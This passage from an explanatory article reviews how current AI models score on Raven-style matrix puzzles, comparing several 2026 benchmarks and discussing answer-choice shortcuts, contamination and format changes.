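Moving the blank lowered both models' scores by 33 points. The move doesn't seem to make the puzzles harder, since people did slightly better. GPT-4 also located the blank correctly in all nine positions of a simple test puzzle, so misreading the format probably doesn't explain the drop. A more likely cause is that language models learn by predicting what comes next. The answer is the next item in the text when the blank is in the bottom-right corner, but anywhere else the model also has to use cells that come after the blank.

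Replacing digits with symbols made little difference to the models' scores, which suggests that they weren't just recalling familiar runs of digits. But Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out progressions, because the symbols have no order. GPT-3 had done especially badly on progressions, so the two-point drop in the table may understate how much the later models lost from the switch to symbols.

### Ten models on images and text

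*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* introduced the NeuroCognition benchmark in March 2026 and tested ten models that can process images. The benchmark includes 140 RAVEN puzzles, 20 from each layout, and 200 newly generated text puzzles.

Each cell of a text puzzle contains a string of characters. One main rule applies to the rows and another to the columns. For example, the strings might grow by two characters at each step along a row, while every string in the first column begins with a digit. The model either chooses from eight answers or writes its own. If it writes its own, a program accepts any string that follows the rules.

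| Model | Text, eight choices | Text, free answer | RAVEN images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48.5% | 57.0% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.5% | 46.0% | 40.0% |
| GLM 4.6V | 32.0% | 17.0% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4* | 56.0% | 38.5% | 20.7% |
| o4-mini | 45.0% | 41.0% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 56.0% | 18.6% |
| GLM 4.5V | 3.5% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.5% | 49.5% | 10.0% |
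| Grok 4 Fast* | 69.0% | 55.5% | 8.6% |
| Average | 47.0% | 42.1% | 24.4% |

(The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning for the two models with asterisks, which otherwise used up their output limit.)

For these models, broad pretraining did not replace training on RAVEN's images. The best image score, 49.3%, is far below both the published human average of 84.4% and the 95.0% that the Scattering Compositional Learner, a much smaller network, scored on I-RAVEN after training on 42,000 puzzles. A model that only guessed would usually score between about 7% and 18% on 140 puzzles, so three of the ten models did no better than guessing.

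The text scores are harder to compare with human scores. In a pilot, nine people scored above chance but far from perfectly, and they rated the mental effort at 6.5 out of 7.

The text puzzles differ from the RAVEN puzzles in content as well as format. They have two main rules instead of four or eight, and the rules are about things like vowels and capital letters. The gap between the columns therefore reflects differences in the puzzles as well as in perception, so it doesn't by itself show that the models can infer rules but can't see well.

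Another NeuroCognition test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, gives a better idea of what the models can see. The solver matches cards by the colour, shape or number of their symbols, and has to learn from feedback which of these to use. On the easier version, where the top score is 1, GPT-5 scored 0.85 from written descriptions and 0.82 from images, while Grok 4.1 Fast dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. Weak vision probably explains much of Grok's failure on RAVEN, but GPT-5 can evidently recognise and count simple shapes. GPT-5 may still have trouble seeing the RAVEN puzzles clearly, because they use similar greys and sizes, and the researchers put all sixteen panels into one image. If it does see them clearly, it must be failing to find or apply the rules.

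The scores by layout suggest that at least one model struggles partly because of the number of rules. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 58% on the three layouts with one component and 26% on the four with two, which have twice as many rules. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL also did worse with two components, but only by about ten points. The people tested on RAVEN scored about 86% with one component and 84% with two.

The image puzzles use RAVEN's original answer choices, so the models could have found the right answer without the matrix by picking the choice with the most common values. They had no labelled puzzles from which to learn this shortcut, but they might have favoured the most typical answer, as human test-takers sometimes do. Most of the scores are too low for the shortcut to have helped much. Whether it helped Qwen3-VL, which scored 49.3%, is less clear. Testing that model on the answer choices alone,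 or on I-RAVEN, would show how much of its score depended on the matrix.

### Recognising a rule and applying it

To find out where models go wrong, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StemBind*, asked several questions about the same picture. Some were about what the picture shows, one was about which rule governs it, and one was the puzzle itself. They used 2,298 puzzles of nine kinds, including pattern puzzles like Raven's as well as paper-folding and mental rotation, and tested 24 versions of recent models. These are the scores of five leading ones:

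| Model | What the picture shows | Which rule | Full puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 71.9% | 44.7% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 24.3% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2% | 60.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.8% | 56.2% | 30.7% |
| Grok 4.2 beta | 49.3% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

All but two of the 24 models did better on the rule questions than on the full puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the exceptions. Even when models answered both the perception and the rule questions correctly, they got the puzzle wrong 51.2% of the time. In one kind of error that He and colleagues describe, a model gives the correct rule, that objects cycle through the positions in a matrix, but then picks an answer with the object in the wrong place.

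He and colleagues also gave some of the models verified help in stages, first a description of the picture, then the rule, then how the rule applies to the puzzle. They traced most failures to that last step. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on perception by 2.4 points but lowered its score on the full puzzles by 4.6.

The 51.2% figure probably overstates how much trouble models have applying rules. A model picks the rule from a list, which is easier than finding it unaided, and some correct choices will be lucky guesses. A model can also recognise that objects move without working out how far.

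NeuroCognition gave models hints about the kinds of rule to look for. For the images, these included the five rule types from the 1990 study of Raven's test. Average accuracy didn't change significantly in any format. The researchers infer that models struggle with the abstract reasoning rather than with knowing which patterns to consider. That fits the StemBind results, but a hint to look for progressions also wouldn't help a model that misreads the shades of grey.

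One of GPT-5's wrong answers on the text puzzles seems partly right. The missing string had to contain four capital letters and five lower-case vowels, and GPT-5 wrote "aeiOuEsTH". This has four capitals, but GPT-5 had used a rule requiring six vowels of either case instead of five lower-case ones. A rule counting all vowels may also have fitted the given strings, just as several rules fitted the circle puzzle.

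### Drawing the missing tile

A solver that has to produce the answer can't find it by comparing the choices. Open-ended questions require this in text, and *TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) does the same for images. It has ten kinds of visual puzzle, including a 3×3 matrix with a missing tile. A model can either choose from five tiles or draw the missing one.

The matrices follow rules about the shape, colour, size, rotation and number of objects. In the simpler puzzles, an attribute depends only on the column, so the missing tile has the same value as the two tiles above it. In the hardest puzzles, the attribute depends on both the row and the column, so that three values each appear once in every row and column.

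In the multiple-choice version, as in RAVEN, a solver can pick the right tile without looking at the matrix, because each of the four wrong tiles differs from the right one in a single attribute (shape, colour, rotation or number of objects). These near-misses only stop a solver from rejecting tiles that look out of place, though Medeiros presents them as a protection against shortcuts.

The drawing version has no such clue. A program accepts a drawing only if its structural similarity to the correct tile is at least 0.997, where 1 means identical. A solver that finds the right answer but draws it slightly out of place may fail, so a failed drawing isn't always a failure of reasoning. Medeiros published the benchmark without any model scores.

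### Has pretraining replaced the puzzles or hidden them?

A model that solves matrices without special training on them may have learned to find patterns from its broad pretraining data, much as people learn to from everyday life. In that case, pretraining has removed the need for a million puzzles. Alternatively, the puzzles may have been in the pretraining data, which researchers call contamination. RAVEN has been public since 2019, along with its answers and many papers explaining its rules.

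A Turkish study from November 2026, *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?*, gives some support to the first reading. Sule, Ince and colleagues gave small vision-language models extra training on visual puzzles from four collections, including preparation questions for Turkey's centres for gifted pupils. The best mixture drew on two collections with 3,768 training puzzles in total, far fewer than PGM has, and raised accuracy from 24.7% to 48.8%.

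None of the puzzles are from RAVEN, and half of the 400 test puzzles came from the same two collections as the training puzzles. The gain from training is therefore weak evidence for Sule and colleagues' claim that models can "genuinely learn logical deduction". Other training runs made the models worse, and some models got stuck repeating text or returned nothing.

The simplest test for contamination is to compare a model's scores on published and unpublished puzzles. TrackingAI, an independent website, did this with IQ tests when OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, the model scored 136 on a public test and 116 on one that TrackingAI had kept private. The gap could come from leaked questions or from a difference in difficulty between the tests. The comparison would be more convincing if the same people had taken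 both.

New puzzles rule out remembered answers more directly. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argue in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that GPT-3 can't have seen the Digit Matrices or anything very similar, because they invented the puzzles for their study. The NeuroCognition text puzzles were also new, and GPT-5 wrote acceptable answers to 60.5% of them. It had no answer choices to guess from, and matrix puzzles don't usually have rules about vowels and capitals. This is good evidence that at least some of the ability carries over from general training. Contamination also can't have helped much on RAVEN's images, since most of the models did badly on them.

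Even a new puzzle can have familiar rules and a familiar format. A model may never have seen a particular matrix, but its training data may include dozens of explanations of how to solve matrices. Changing the format while keeping the rules tests for this. GPT-4's score fell from 81.0% to 47.7% when the blank was moved, which doesn't prove contamination but does show that its skill was narrower than the higher score suggested.

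Changes like these can also introduce new difficulties. In a related task, models had to continue letter patterns in a scrambled alphabet, and GPT-4 did much worse than people. Webb and colleagues suspected that it was bad at counting positions in the new alphabet, not at seeing the pattern. When they let it write and run code, it used the code to find the positions and did about as well as people. That explanation doesn't easily apply to the moved blank, which requires no extra counting.

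Wider ranges of values would be another useful control for text matrices. The sequence 2, 4, 6 is common in ordinary writing, while 4731, 4733, 4735 is rare. A model that has inferred "add two" should be able to apply it to both. Researchers would have to check separately that the model can do the arithmetic, or this control would have the same problem as the scrambled alphabet.

These controls need repeating on current models, which have improved greatly on at least one related test, ARC-AGI-2. In this test, which grew out of Chollet's work on measuring intelligence, solvers must infer rules from a few examples of changes to coloured grids. GPT-5 scored 9.9%. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 list 95.8% for GPT-6.2, 94.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Claude Fable 5.2.

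Among six of the NeuroCognition models, scores on RAVEN's images correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2. Six models are too few for a firm prediction, but today's models may well do much better on RAVEN than the ones in the table. A high score on the original puzzles could still come from contamination or the answer-choice shortcut. Newly generated matrices with I-RAVEN's answer choices and the blank in different places would be a much better test.
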